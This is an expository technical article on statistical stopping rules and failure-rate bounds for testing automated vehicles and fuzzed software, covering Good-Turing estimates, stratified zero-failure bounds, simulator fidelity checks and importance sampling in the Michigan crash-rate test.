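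The guarantee also has the same form as the zero-failure bound. If a scenario type with a probability of at least 0.0001 existed, the testers would have had at least a 99% chance of seeing it. Hauer and colleagues express this as a 99% probability that no such type exists, a stronger claim that would need a prior.

The paper acknowledges other limits. The model assumes independent observations, and more driving in flat country will not show what happens in the mountains. The paper also offers no method for choosing the probability of the imaginary type. Three of its four data sets are fictional. The fourth sorts real American driving data into six types chosen in advance, so no new type could have appeared.

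The result also depends on how finely the catalogue divides traffic into types. A catalogue whose only type is "driving" is complete after one observation. Hauer and colleagues note that clustering software can produce different numbers of types depending on how it measures similarity.

### How much of traffic is still unseen

Even if the probability of each unseen type is below a certain limit, their combined probability can be much higher. Suppose that traffic contains 1,000 rare types with a probability of 0.00001 each. Each is well below 0.0001, but together they make up 1% of traffic. After 50,000 observations, about 600 of them would still be unseen, so roughly one situation in 165 would belong to an unseen type.

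In this case, the recording would contain about 300 types seen only once, and waiting for all of them to appear again would raise the coupon calculation's requirement to more than 500,000 scenarios. But the calculation doesn't estimate what share of traffic the unseen types make up.

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* credits Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher, with estimators for the probability of an event that has never occurred before.

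The Good-Turing estimate follows from a short calculation. Let type i have probability pᵢ, and let the testers make n independent observations. They miss type i with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n, so the chance that the next observation is of an unseen type is, on average,

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^n.

They see type i exactly once with probability n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1). If f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, its average divided by n is

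Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1).

If any one of the n observations had come last, it would have been a new type only if that type appeared nowhere else in the record. The fraction of observations that meet this condition is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. This fraction estimates the chance of a new type after n − 1 observations, which for large n is almost the same as the chance that the next observation, after all n, is new.

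In the example with 1,000 rare types, the testers would expect to see 303 types exactly once. Dividing 303 by 50,000 gives 0.6%, which matches the true share of unseen types.

### When the search changes what it finds

Software testers already use this estimate to decide when to stop fuzzing, which is automated testing with huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. A blackbox fuzzer always alters the same starting inputs, called seeds. A greybox fuzzer adds an input to its seeds whenever that input reaches new code, so it explores the program faster.

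*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each piece of code reached by a test as a species observed by a biologist. Bugs also count as species, so an input that triggers the first failure also discovers a new species. The chance of a first failure (the residual risk) therefore cannot exceed the chance of discovering a new species. The framework assumes that the probability of observing each species does not change substantially during the testing campaign.

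Greybox fuzzing breaks that assumption. Each new seed makes the code around it easier to reach, so early results understate what the fuzzer can now find. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the true risk. Actually reaching the risk they estimate might take a campaign orders of magnitude longer. Liyanage (2021), in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, reports that the bias shrinks as the campaign goes on.

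Böhme and colleagues proposed two corrections. The reset estimator counts only the discoveries made since a recent seed was added. The mean local estimator keeps a separate record for each seed, makes a Good-Turing estimate from each, and averages the estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer now chooses each seed.

For example, suppose that an old seed has produced 9,900 inputs and 9 species seen once, while a new seed has produced 100 inputs and 5 such species. The pooled estimate is 14/10,000, or 0.14%. If the fuzzer now chooses each seed half the time, the mean local estimate is

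0.5 × 9/9,900 + 0.5 × 5/100 = 2.5%,

which is 18 times higher.

Liyanage reports that the mean local version of Good-Turing almost never underestimated the discovery probability. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) later measured both corrections on eight programs. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the reset estimator was too low by a factor of about 2,600, and the mean local estimator was too high by a factor of about 70. Part of the reset estimator's error may come from their formula, which divides the number of recent discoveries by the number of inputs in the whole campaign.

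An estimate that is 70 times too high is safe but makes testing run longer than necessary. It is too high partly because a single input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code at once, and each of them counts as a species seen once. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one such species, which reduced the average error to a factor of about 33. The change helped much more with blackbox fuzzing, where there is no adaptive bias. In tests of the font library FreeType with a threshold of 0.0001, the right time to stop was after 93 minutes. Testing would have stopped after 355 minutes with the ordinary Good-Turing estimate and after 92 minutes with theirs.

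*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes another method, which shuffles the inputs within each stretch of the campaign in which the seeds hardly change. The shuffled inputs behave roughly like draws from one fixed distribution, so the standard estimators apply to them.

Driving tests often adapt in a similar way. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Make Full Use of Testing Information*, direct new scenarios towards regions that look hazardous and stop when their search algorithm converges. They warn that a search stopped this way can settle on one hazardous region while others remain. It then finds nothing new because it keeps returning to the same region, so the lack of discoveries is weak evidence about what else can happen in traffic.

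Even if perfectly corrected, the fuzzing estimates would give only the chance that the fuzzer's next input is new, and users don't choose their inputs the way a fuzzer does. Similarly, a developer of a driving policy who estimates how likely the next scenario they choose to test is to reveal something new still doesn't know the chance of meeting something new on the next trip.

### WM-Cov: three signs that testing has levelled off

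Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a stopping rule for simulators built on world models, which are neural networks that generate traffic scenes and react to the car under test. Such a simulator can produce endless scenarios, including impossible ones. The rule looks at the most recent runs and lets the testers stop when three quantities fall below tolerances they have chosen:

- the growth in coverage, which is the share of the requested conditions and behaviours that valid runs have produced
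- the number of new kinds of valid failure
- the width of the uncertainty interval around the estimated failure probability.

The share of faulty runs must also stay low, and no required condition may still be missing.

The checks on validity are the most convincing part. Of 1,219 dangerous-looking events from one traffic simulator, 690 were artefacts, such as an emergency stop at a break in the map. In another experiment, 56 of the 360 requested runs with two learned policies, UniAD and VAD, were only partly completed, so counting every requested run as coverage would have overstated what the policies had faced.

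Deciding what counts as a new kind of failure is harder, and a rule that ends testing when no new kinds appear depends on that judgement. In an audit of 141 events, the labels agreed exactly for only 41%, mostly because they differed on which failures were duplicates.

Cui and colleagues stop testing after 66 runs in their demonstration, but the stopping rule they describe for it leaves out the interval width. Including it would have made a large difference, because even 66 failure-free runs drawn independently from real use would have given a 95% upper bound of 4.4% on the failure probability.

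WM-Cov selects runs partly for their risk, so they were not random draws. In the traffic simulator, valid failures made up 19% of the events but 99 of the 100 that WM-Cov selected. An interval computed from selected runs can be very narrow and still be centred on the wrong value. To estimate the failure rate, the testers would need a separate random sample or a correction for the selection.

The rule also sets no limit on the failure probability. A policy that fails in 10% of its runs, always in the same few ways, will eventually satisfy all three conditions. Testers can use the conditions to judge when further runs will add little, but someone still has to decide whether the policy is acceptable. Cui and colleagues say their evidence does not establish that a policy is safe.

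### A minimum number of tests per cell

Testers can also divide the range of conditions into cells, such as a band of speeds combined with a class of road surface, and require a minimum number of tests in each. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, derive this number from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. For a margin of ε and an accepted error of δ, each cell needs

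n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent tests. With a margin of 0.001 and 99% confidence, this is

ln 200 / 0.000002 = 2,649,159 tests per cell,

or about 2.6 million. A zero-failure test needs 4,603 to show a failure probability below 0.001 at the same confidence.

The formula requires so many tests because it has to work for any success rate. If a policy fails half its tests, the observed rate varies widely by chance, and measuring it to within 0.001 takes millions of runs. The observed rate varies much less when failures are rare. The Hoeffding bound does not account for this, so the number of tests grows with 1/ε², whereas the zero-failure count grows only with 1/ε. However, the Hoeffding test gives an estimate no matter how many failures occur, while the zero-failure test ends at the first one.

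Arab and colleagues state that the guarantee holds in every cell at once, but their formula covers only one cell. To cover K cells at once, the 2 in the logarithm has to become 2K. Their case study has 1,165 cells, which raises the requirement to about 6.2 million tests per cell and 7.2 billion in all. Even zero-failure tests would need 11,660 runs per cell, or 13.6 million in total, to show that every cell meets the target.

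A developer who only wants to bound the overall failure rate doesn't need either number, because 4,603 failure-free tests drawn from the operational profile are enough, however many cells they fall into.

The case study is far from these numbers. A truck blocks a T-junction, and an automated car has to stop or steer around it. Arab and colleagues ran one simulation for each feasible combination of speed and time to collision (a cell). They report 100% coverage of the parameter space, even though the car crashed in 19% of the cells. In many of those cells, no manoeuvre could have prevented the crash. With one run per cell, their formula gives a margin of more than 100 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is too wide to estimate the failure probability in any one cell.

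### What complete coverage leaves open

A policy can fail in a situation of a type that is missing from the catalogue, or in one of a known type. Its failure probability p therefore satisfies

p ≤ u + v,

where u is the chance that the next situation is of a missing type, and v is the chance that it is of a known type and the policy fails. Evidence that the catalogue is complete limits u. It doesn't limit v.

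Suppose one type of scenario makes up 60% of traffic and the policy fails in 10% of the concrete cases of that type. A tester who runs one randomly chosen case of each type has a 90% chance of seeing no failure in the case from this type. The tests then cover every type, but the policy fails in at least 6% of all situations. Running more tests of each type would help only by increasing the total number of tests, which the zero-failure formula already takes into account.

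The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of discovering a new scenario type doesn't limit the chance of failure in types already seen. In fuzzing, the chance of a discovery is an upper bound on the chance of a first failure only because a failure counts as a discovery. Suppose a policy passes 10,000 independent tests in which every scenario type occurs at least twice. No type occurs only once, so the estimated chance of a discovery is zero. But a policy that fails on average once in 10,000 situations has a 37% chance of passing all these tests. The zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound of 0.0003 on the failure rate, which better reflects what the tests show.

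Coverage can still support part of a failure-rate claim. The developers fix the catalogue and then collect fresh driving data. Any situation outside the catalogue counts as a failure of the catalogue, so the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound on u. To claim a failure probability below 0.001 with 99% confidence, they could allow 0.0005 each for u and v and split the accepted error equally. They would need

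ln 0.005 / ln 0.9995 = 10,594

fresh observations that all fit the catalogue, and the same number of failure-free tests on known types. The tests must follow the real frequencies of the types and of the concrete cases within them.

This is more than four times the 4,603 tests the direct method requires. But human drivers can supply the observations, and the developers can reuse them after retraining, provided traffic stays the same and the new policy does not get into situations that human drivers avoid. The developers have to repeat only the simulated tests for each version.

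Simon Burton of the car-parts supplier Bosch takes a similar view of such criteria in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020). They can help engineers plan their effort and estimate the remaining failure rate, but the estimates rest on assumptions that other evidence must confirm.

The catalogue of scenario types is easier to reuse for a new software version than the tests are. Hauer and colleagues describe a test in which a car changes lanes into a gap between two others. With one version of the software, the car cuts in too close and fails. Another version keeps a larger distance from other cars, so the gap is too small and the car stays in its lane. It passes, but the test no longer contains a lane change, so a tester would be wrong to mark that scenario type as covered.

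## A failure probability per scenario, and what a simulator adds

To turn a catalogue of scenario types into a failure-rate claim, testers need to know how often each type occurs and how often the policy fails in it. Zhao and colleagues combine the two into the probability of failure per scenario, the chance that a vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile. The assessor decides what counts as a failure, for example a crash or a near miss.

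### A weighted sum over classes

Suppose developers divide traffic into classes that don't overlap, such as logical scenarios. If class i makes up a share sᵢ of real use, and the vehicle fails in a fraction pᵢ of the concrete cases in that class, its failure probability per scenario is

p = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ.

For example, three classes might make up 90%, 9% and 1% of traffic, with failure probabilities of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.05. The weighted sum is 0.00068, and the rarest class contributes about three quarters of it. A tester who ran equal numbers of tests in each class and pooled the results would, on average, estimate a failure rate of 0.017, about 25 times the true rate.

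The definition mirrors the probability of failure on demand, so assessors can reuse the reactor methods, including conservative Bayesian inference. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether whole trips might be a better unit than scenarios. They also warn that new roads and roadworks change the shares over time.

The earlier *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) sets a separate limit for each class instead of adding the classes up. The limit is the tolerable rate of an outcome per hour divided by the number of times the class occurs per hour. If the tolerable rate is one fatal crash in 10 million hours, a situation that arises once an hour may end in a fatal crash at most once in 10 million runs. Passing 10 million runs in a row would not show this, because a system exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of doing so. For a situation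 that arises once in 1,000 hours, the limit is one in 10,000 runs, and 29,956 passes in a row are enough for 95% confidence.

The separate limits don't control the total. A vehicle that is exactly at the limit in each of 200 classes has 200 times the tolerable rate overall. A developer could also double the allowance for a class by splitting it in two, because each half would occur half as often. The weighted sum avoids this problem because splitting a class doesn't change p.

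### Which way of testing removes a fault

Zhao and colleagues also ask whether scenario-based or mileage-based testing leaves the safer vehicle. They adapt the model of Frankl and colleagues to a vehicle with a single fault, which causes a failure with probability p per scenario. If a test reveals the fault, the developers remove it completely and add no new one. Mileage-based testing amounts to t random draws from the operational profile, so the expected failure probability afterwards is

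p(1 − p)^t.

In scenario-based testing, the testers run tᵢ tests in class i, and each has a probability dᵢ of revealing the fault. The expected failure probability afterwards is

p × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ.

Some faults, such as a tendency to misjudge distances, can appear anywhere. If every class has the same detection probability d, scenario-based testing leaves the safer vehicle exactly when d is greater than p, that is, when the chosen tests trigger the fault more often than ordinary traffic does.

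Other faults affect only one class. Suppose the testers divide their tests equally among n classes and draw the cases within each class in their natural proportions. Scenario-based testing then does better if the affected class makes up much less than 1/n of traffic, and mileage-based testing does better if it makes up much more. (The paper's last sentence on this comparison names the wrong winner, but its derivation is right.)

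For example, suppose a fault has p = 0.0001 and developers can run 10,000 tests, either drawn at random or split evenly across 100 classes. Random tests miss the fault 37% of the time, whichever class it affects. If that class makes up 0.1% of traffic, the fault causes a failure in a tenth of its cases, and 100 tests of the class almost never miss it. If the class makes up half of traffic, the fault causes a failure in only one case in 5,000, and 100 tests miss it 98% of the time. Developers rarely know in advance which kind of fault they have.

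### The zero-failure bound for unequal sampling

This comparison predicts how well testing removes a fault. To claim a failure rate for the finished vehicle, testers need a version of the zero-failure bound that holds when they haven't sampled the classes in proportion to use.

Suppose they run nᵢ tests in class i, drawing the cases within each class as they occur in real use, and the vehicle passes them all. The probability of this record is

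(1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × … ≤ e^−(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …).

With an accepted error of α, the bound must cover every combination of failure probabilities that gives this record a chance of at least α. All such combinations satisfy

n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … ≤ −ln α.

The next step is to find how large the overall failure probability can be under this limit. Adding one unit to nᵢpᵢ raises the overall probability by sᵢ/nᵢ, so the worst case puts all the failures in the class where nᵢ/sᵢ is smallest. This gives the stratified zero-failure bound:

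p ≤ −ln α / (smallest nᵢ/sᵢ).

At 95% confidence, −ln α is about 3. The table applies the bound to 3,000 passed tests in classes that make up 90%, 9% and 1% of use.

| Tests in the three classes | Bound with no other evidence | Bound if the common class cannot fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 / 270 / 30 (the operational profile) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.0027 | 0.00027 |
| 0 / 2,700 / 300 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |

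With equal numbers of tests, the common class has the smallest ratio, 1,000/0.9 = 1,111, so the bound is 3/1,111 = 0.0027. If the developers can rule out failures in that class, the smallest remaining ratio is 1,000/0.09 = 11,111, and the bound is ten times lower. In the last row, the common class has no tests, so without other evidence the vehicle might fail in all of it.

Without other evidence, testers cannot do better than follow the operational profile. The average of the ratios nᵢ/sᵢ, weighted by the shares, equals the total number of tests, so the smallest ratio cannot exceed that total. Concentrating on dangerous situations lowers the bound only if other evidence shows that the ordinary ones are safe. That evidence doesn't have to rule out failures entirely. If analysis shows that the failure probability in the common class is at most 0.0001, that class adds at most 0.00009, and the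 equal split still gives a bound of 0.00036.

### When use differs from the tests

In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) derived this bound for nuclear protection systems, where the classes are types of plant incident. They wanted to know what a test still proves if the incidents occur at different frequencies from those the testers assumed. They state that the protection system at Sizewell B underwent 5,000 simulated demands, but they don't give the result.

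The bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of a class's true share to its share of the tests, which is equivalent to dividing the number of tests by that ratio. The same holds for continuous operation, including road mileage. Suppose a car covers 46 million km without unintended braking, with 5% of the distance in cities, but its buyers do 25% of their driving there. The ratio is five, so the record counts as only 9.2 million km. At 99% confidence, the bound is then one unintended braking in 2 million km instead of one in 10 million.

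Rare classes are the most sensitive to such errors. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread across five classes. One class makes up 0.2% of the profile and gets six tests. They then suppose any class could be 10 percentage points more common than expected.

| Test plan | Total tests | 95% bound in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Profile known exactly | 3,000 | 0.001 |
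| Profile uncertain, no extra tests | 3,000 | 0.040 |
| 300 extra tests in the rarest class | 3,300 | 0.0023 |
| 300 extra tests in every class | 4,500 | 0.001 |

The simple formula gives 0.051 in the second row, while an exact calculation gives 0.040. The formula gives too high a value when a class has only a few tests, but that is the safer direction for an error.

Smaller uncertainties about the profile take few extra tests to cover. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest at least five tests for every class, which would add at most 250 tests for 50 very rare classes to the 4,600 or so needed for a target of 0.001 at 99% confidence. The claim then holds as long as none of those classes makes up more than about 0.1% of use. Testers who know almost nothing about the profile need many more tests. If there are 20 classes and they know only that none exceeds 20% of use, each class needs 921 tests, or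 about 18,400 in all.

Researchers often measure how representative a set of scenarios is by the distance between its distribution and that of recorded traffic. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that the recordings may be too sparse to give the true distribution, and uses Bayesian inference to include this uncertainty in the result. But a small distance does not guarantee a small error in the bound. If a class makes up 1% of use but only 0.01% of the tests, the two distributions can differ by only about one percentage point while the bound is 100 times too low.

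When some tests fail, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes reweighting the results of existing tests that don't follow the profile. The testers multiply the observed failure rate in each class by the class's share of use and add up the products. With 1,000 tests in each of the three classes above, one failure in the most common class adds 0.0009 to the estimate, and one in the rarest adds 0.00001. The paper's margin of error is proportional to the square root of the observed failure rate, so it is zero when nothing fails, and the testers still need the zero-failure bound in that case.

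All of these corrections assume that the failure probability within each class stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) avoids that assumption. In its example, an unchanged vehicle moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. With only two classes, adverse and ordinary, Bishop and Povyakalo's factor is 91/86, so 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios would count as about 945 summer ones.

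That is reasonable only if adverse and ordinary scenarios are each as hard in summer as in winter. Low sun and heavy holiday traffic could make the summer ones harder. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues instead assume only that the assessor is 90% sure that summer driving is no more dangerous overall than winter driving, and 80% sure for each season that the failure probability is at most 0.0001. Using conservative Bayesian inference with a target of 0.001, they find that 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Most of the difference between 945 and 120 comes from how much the assessor assumes about the scenarios within each class.

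### Checking a simulator against the road

If the tests run in a simulator, the failure probability within a class may also differ from that on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a check they call risk estimation fidelity. A simulator passes if its estimated failure probability is within a chosen tolerance of the estimate from the road, with a chosen confidence.

They illustrate it with invented numbers, counting near misses as failures. The tolerance is 2 percentage points, and the required confidence is 95%.

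| Step | Near misses | Estimated rate | Confidence that the gap is within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 17 in 500 | 3.4% | – |
| Simulator | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Same simulator, more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.9% | 95% |

The first comparison shows a gap of 1.15 points, with a standard error of 0.88 points. Zhao and colleagues treat the error as normally distributed, which leaves a 17% chance that the true gap exceeds the tolerance. Nearly all of that 17% is the chance that failures are more frequent on the road than in the simulator. The check treats both directions alike, though Zhao and colleagues note that missing a real hazard is far more serious than predicting a failure that never happens on the road. Doubling the number of simulated runs is not enough to pass the check, so the developers improve the simulator, which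 then passes narrowly.

The procedure allows the simulator to be adjusted and retested on the same 500 road scenarios until it passes. This is a form of optional stopping, and it can also overfit the simulator to those scenarios. A final check against fresh scenarios would avoid both problems.

Zhao and colleagues then run 50,000 further scenarios in the improved simulator and see 1,415 near misses, a rate of 2.83%. The 95% interval for the simulated rate runs from 2.69% to 2.98%. This is very precise, but it describes the simulator. The difference between the two estimates has three parts:

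- the sampling error in the simulator, which shrinks with more simulated runs
- the simulator's bias, which only a better simulator can reduce
- the sampling error on the road, which shrinks only with more road tests.

With 50,000 simulated runs, the simulator's near-miss rate has almost no sampling error. But 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios are compatible with a true road rate anywhere from 1.8% to 5.0%. The 95% interval for the gap between simulator and road is therefore 3.5 percentage points wide with 2,000 simulated runs and 3.2 with 50,000, and it would still be almost 3.2 with infinitely many.

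The simulation therefore adds almost nothing to the claim about the road in this example. Adding the 2-percentage-point tolerance to the simulator's upper limit of 2.98% gives an upper limit of 4.98% for the road, compared with 5.0% from the 500 road scenarios alone.

### Failures too rare to observe

Near misses, at a rate of 3.4%, are common enough to count. If the failure of interest happens once in 1,000 scenarios, 500 road scenarios have a 61% chance of containing none. If they contain none, a simulator in which the vehicle never fails would match the road results exactly. The standard error formula would give zero for both estimates, so the simulator would pass at any tolerance and confidence level. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation fails for rare events, and that a simulator may pass because its errors happen to match those of a small road sample.

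A better formula would not solve the problem. To support a target of 0.001, the tolerance must be below 0.001. If neither the road nor the simulator shows any failures, the developers can establish such a tolerance only by showing that the failure rate on the road is below 0.001. This takes 2,995 failure-free road scenarios at 95% confidence, and those scenarios would prove the claim without a simulator.

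A simulator can also match the real system's failure rate but fail in different scenarios. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) warns that scenarios that look safe in simulation may still fail on the real system. It uses a limited number of real tests to look for these, and notes that methods for estimating an overall average are inefficient at finding rare failures.

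### Replaying real drives in the simulator

Developers can learn more from each real test by replaying it in the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, estimate an average over many simulated drives and then correct it by the average difference between the real drives and their replays. If ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results, n paired drives with unlimited extra simulation are worth at most

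n / (1 − ρ²)

real drives without a simulator. In one test at road intersections, the correlation for the nearest distance to another vehicle was 0.995. With 781 additional simulated drives, 138 paired ones gave as precise an average as 807 real drives alone. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07, and simulation saved no real tests until the researchers trained a network to predict the real result from the simulated one.

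The reported savings from other methods are smaller. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) saved 20–25% of the hardware trials when testing robot arms. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for exact pairs by training a network to predict real results from simulations, older policies and other cities. It cut the variance by up to 38%, which makes each real test worth up to about 1.6 tests without the network. The network can learn from any data, but the tests that correct its predictions must still come from the operational profile.

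These methods estimate averages of quantities that vary from drive to drive, and *Sim2Val* leaves rare, severe outcomes to future work. For a failure probability, the argument about retrained policies still applies, with the simulator replacing the old version. Showing that the vehicle rarely passes a scenario in the simulator but fails it on the road takes as many paired drives as testing on the road directly.

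*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators to help narrow a confidence interval for the failure rate, and the interval remains valid however bad the simulators are. Before each real test, the tester bets against a candidate value of the failure rate, using the simulators to choose the stake. If the candidate is the true rate, the bets are fair, so the tester has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial money by 20. When that happens, the tester excludes the candidate from the 95% confidence interval. Only real results change the tester's money, so a poor simulator leads to worse bets and a wider interval but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee also holds whenever the tester decides to stop. In tests on simulated data and real robots, the intervals were on average about half as wide as those from earlier methods.

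But a better simulator cannot reduce the number of real tests below the zero-failure bound. If the candidate failure rate is p, each pass can multiply the tester's money by at most 1/(1 − p). After n passes, the money has grown by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p)^n, which reaches 20 exactly when (1 − p)^n falls to 0.05. Even with perfect bets, ruling out a failure rate of 0.001 takes 2,995 real tests without a failure.

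To claim more from simulation, developers need evidence other than road failure counts that the simulator can be trusted. Zhao and colleagues suggest using evidence about its physical models and the quality of its development, which an assessor could express as a probability that the failure rate on the road is no higher than in the simulator. If that probability is 95%, and simulated tests give 99% confidence that the simulated failure rate is below the target, the assessor can be at least 94% confident that the road failure rate is below it too. More simulated runs can raise this minimum to no more than 95%.

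## The Michigan crash-rate test: frequent danger, reweighted results

Crashes are as rare in a perfectly realistic simulator as they are on the road. Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a policy crashes no more often, testers would need about a million simulated miles without a crash. Measuring such a rate to within 30% would take about 14 million miles. Researchers at the University of Michigan shorten the test by making simulated drivers do dangerous things far more often than real drivers do, then reweighting the results to correct for the difference.

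*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposed the crash-rate test as part of an assessment that an independent body could carry out on any automated vehicle. Liu, Wang and colleagues revised it in 2026 in two papers with the same title, *Part I* on the method and *Part II* on the results. The assessment consists of a competency test on set scenarios and a "driving intelligence test" in continuous traffic.

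### The competency test

The competency test resembles a driving licence test. Each of its 14 scenarios checks one skill, such as turning left across oncoming traffic or responding to a car that cuts in. For most scenarios, the testers calculate how sharply a vehicle would have to brake, accelerate or change lanes to avoid a collision, and compare this with recorded human driving. They leave out cases that need almost no reaction and cases where a crash is unavoidable, then sample the riskier remaining cases more heavily. The revised test has 783 cases, and the vehicle drives each one three times. It fails a scenario if it collides even once.

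Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, which passed six of the 14 scenarios. When a pedestrian stepped into the road away from a crosswalk, the system hit them in 79% of runs. It also failed the left turn across traffic, though it collided in fewer than 3% of those runs.

Autoware had also passed six scenarios in the 2025 version, but two scenarios have since changed from fail to pass, including the cut-in, and two from pass to fail, including the left turn across traffic. The testers had changed the number of cases in some scenarios, but one of the new failures, merging into a roundabout, had 40 cases both times.

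Passing a few dozen cases is weak evidence about the failure rate. Even if 40 cases were independent draws from real traffic, passing them all would give a 95% upper bound of 7% on that rate. Liu and colleagues attach a confidence level to each pass, but it depends on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one case will also pass similar ones. They don't use this test to estimate a crash rate.

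### Importance sampling

In the second test, testers estimate the crash rate with importance sampling. They draw tests from a proposal distribution chosen to make danger common. They then multiply each result by an importance weight, which is the test's probability in real traffic divided by its probability under the proposal.

Suppose that another car cuts in dangerously on one drive in 1,000, and the testers make this happen on one drive in ten.

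| Kind of drive | Share of real drives | Share of test drives | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a dangerous cut-in | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary | 0.999 | 0.9 | 1.11 |

The test then has four steps:

1. The testers draw 1,000 drives from the proposal. About 100 contain a dangerous cut-in.
2. They run the policy on all of them. Suppose it crashes on 20 of the drives with a cut-in and on none of the others.
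3. They give each crash its weight of 0.01, for a total of 0.2.
4. They divide by the 1,000 drives, which gives a crash probability of 0.0002 per drive.

Without the weights, the estimate would be 0.02, a hundred times too high. Plain sampling would take about 102,000 drives to reach the same precision, with an 82% chance of no crash in the first 1,000.

To see why the correction works, let p(x) be the probability of drive x in real traffic, q(x) its probability under the proposal, and c(x) the chance that the policy crashes on it. The average weighted result is

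Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × c(x) = Σ p(x) × c(x),

which is the real crash probability. This is true of any proposal that can produce every drive on which the policy might crash. If q(x) is zero for one of those drives, the drive disappears from the sum, however many tests follow.

### How the simulator creates danger

The Michigan simulator reproduces Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, with its traffic lights and three roundabouts. Models of human driving control the other vehicles, and each simulated driver has a small chance of briefly overlooking a nearby vehicle, which sometimes causes a crash. The simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Liu and colleagues had used the same records to tune how often the simulated drivers make mistakes, so this agreement is weaker evidence of realism than a match with independent data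 would be.

At each moment, the simulator looks for the vehicle most likely to cause a crash. For each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make, it multiplies the manoeuvre's natural probability by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. Nobody knows that chance in advance, so the testers estimate it with a surrogate model, in which a simulated human driver stands in for the tested system.

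For example, a car in the next lane might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in, and the surrogate might crash in 20% of those cases, for a product of 0.00002. A car ahead might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of braking hard, but the surrogate might crash in only 0.1% of those cases, for a product of 0.000001. The simulator would then make the cut-in more likely and leave the car ahead to drive naturally.

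In the 2025 version, the testers multiply the probability of the dangerous manoeuvre by 3,000, up to a limit of 0.1 at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. The lower limit stops roundabouts and straight roads, where fewer crashes happen, from taking up too much of the test. On a straight road, the cut-in would reach the limit of 0.01. The drive's weight then falls to a hundredth of its previous value if the cut-in happens and rises by about 1% if it doesn't. The simulator multiplies these changes together over the whole drive.

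The weights become unreliable if the testers change too many things at once. Suppose they change 100 independent choices, each of which multiplies the weight by either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average weight is still 1, but a typical drive has a weight below one in a million, so the estimate depends on a few drives with enormous weights. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. They therefore change the behaviour of only one vehicle, and only at critical moments. They point out that crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of American crash deaths in 2018.

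The changed vehicle also has to keep some of its natural behaviour. Otherwise it would never make the manoeuvres that the surrogate rates as harmless, even though they might make the tested policy crash. Liu and colleagues describe the proposal as a weighted average of natural and dangerous behaviour, but their printed formula omits the natural part.

The weights include only the other drivers' choices. In any given situation, the policy behaves the same way in the test as it would in natural traffic, so its own choices cancel out. The testers don't need to know how the policy works, so they can use the method on a learned policy as well as on hand-written code.

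### One crash in 332 miles

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a route around the simulated track, which took 936 hours on rented servers. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would crash once every 332 miles in natural traffic. That is about 1,000 times the human rate.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which describes the simulator, had reported a worse result for the same system: 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, or about 2,000 times the human rate, from about 6,000 laps and, again, 936 hours. More than half of the change in the ratio comes from the human benchmark, which was 1.86 crashes per million miles in the earlier report and 3.00 in the later ones. The rest may come from leaving out laps on which the simulator or the car behaved abnormally, for example when the car got stuck.

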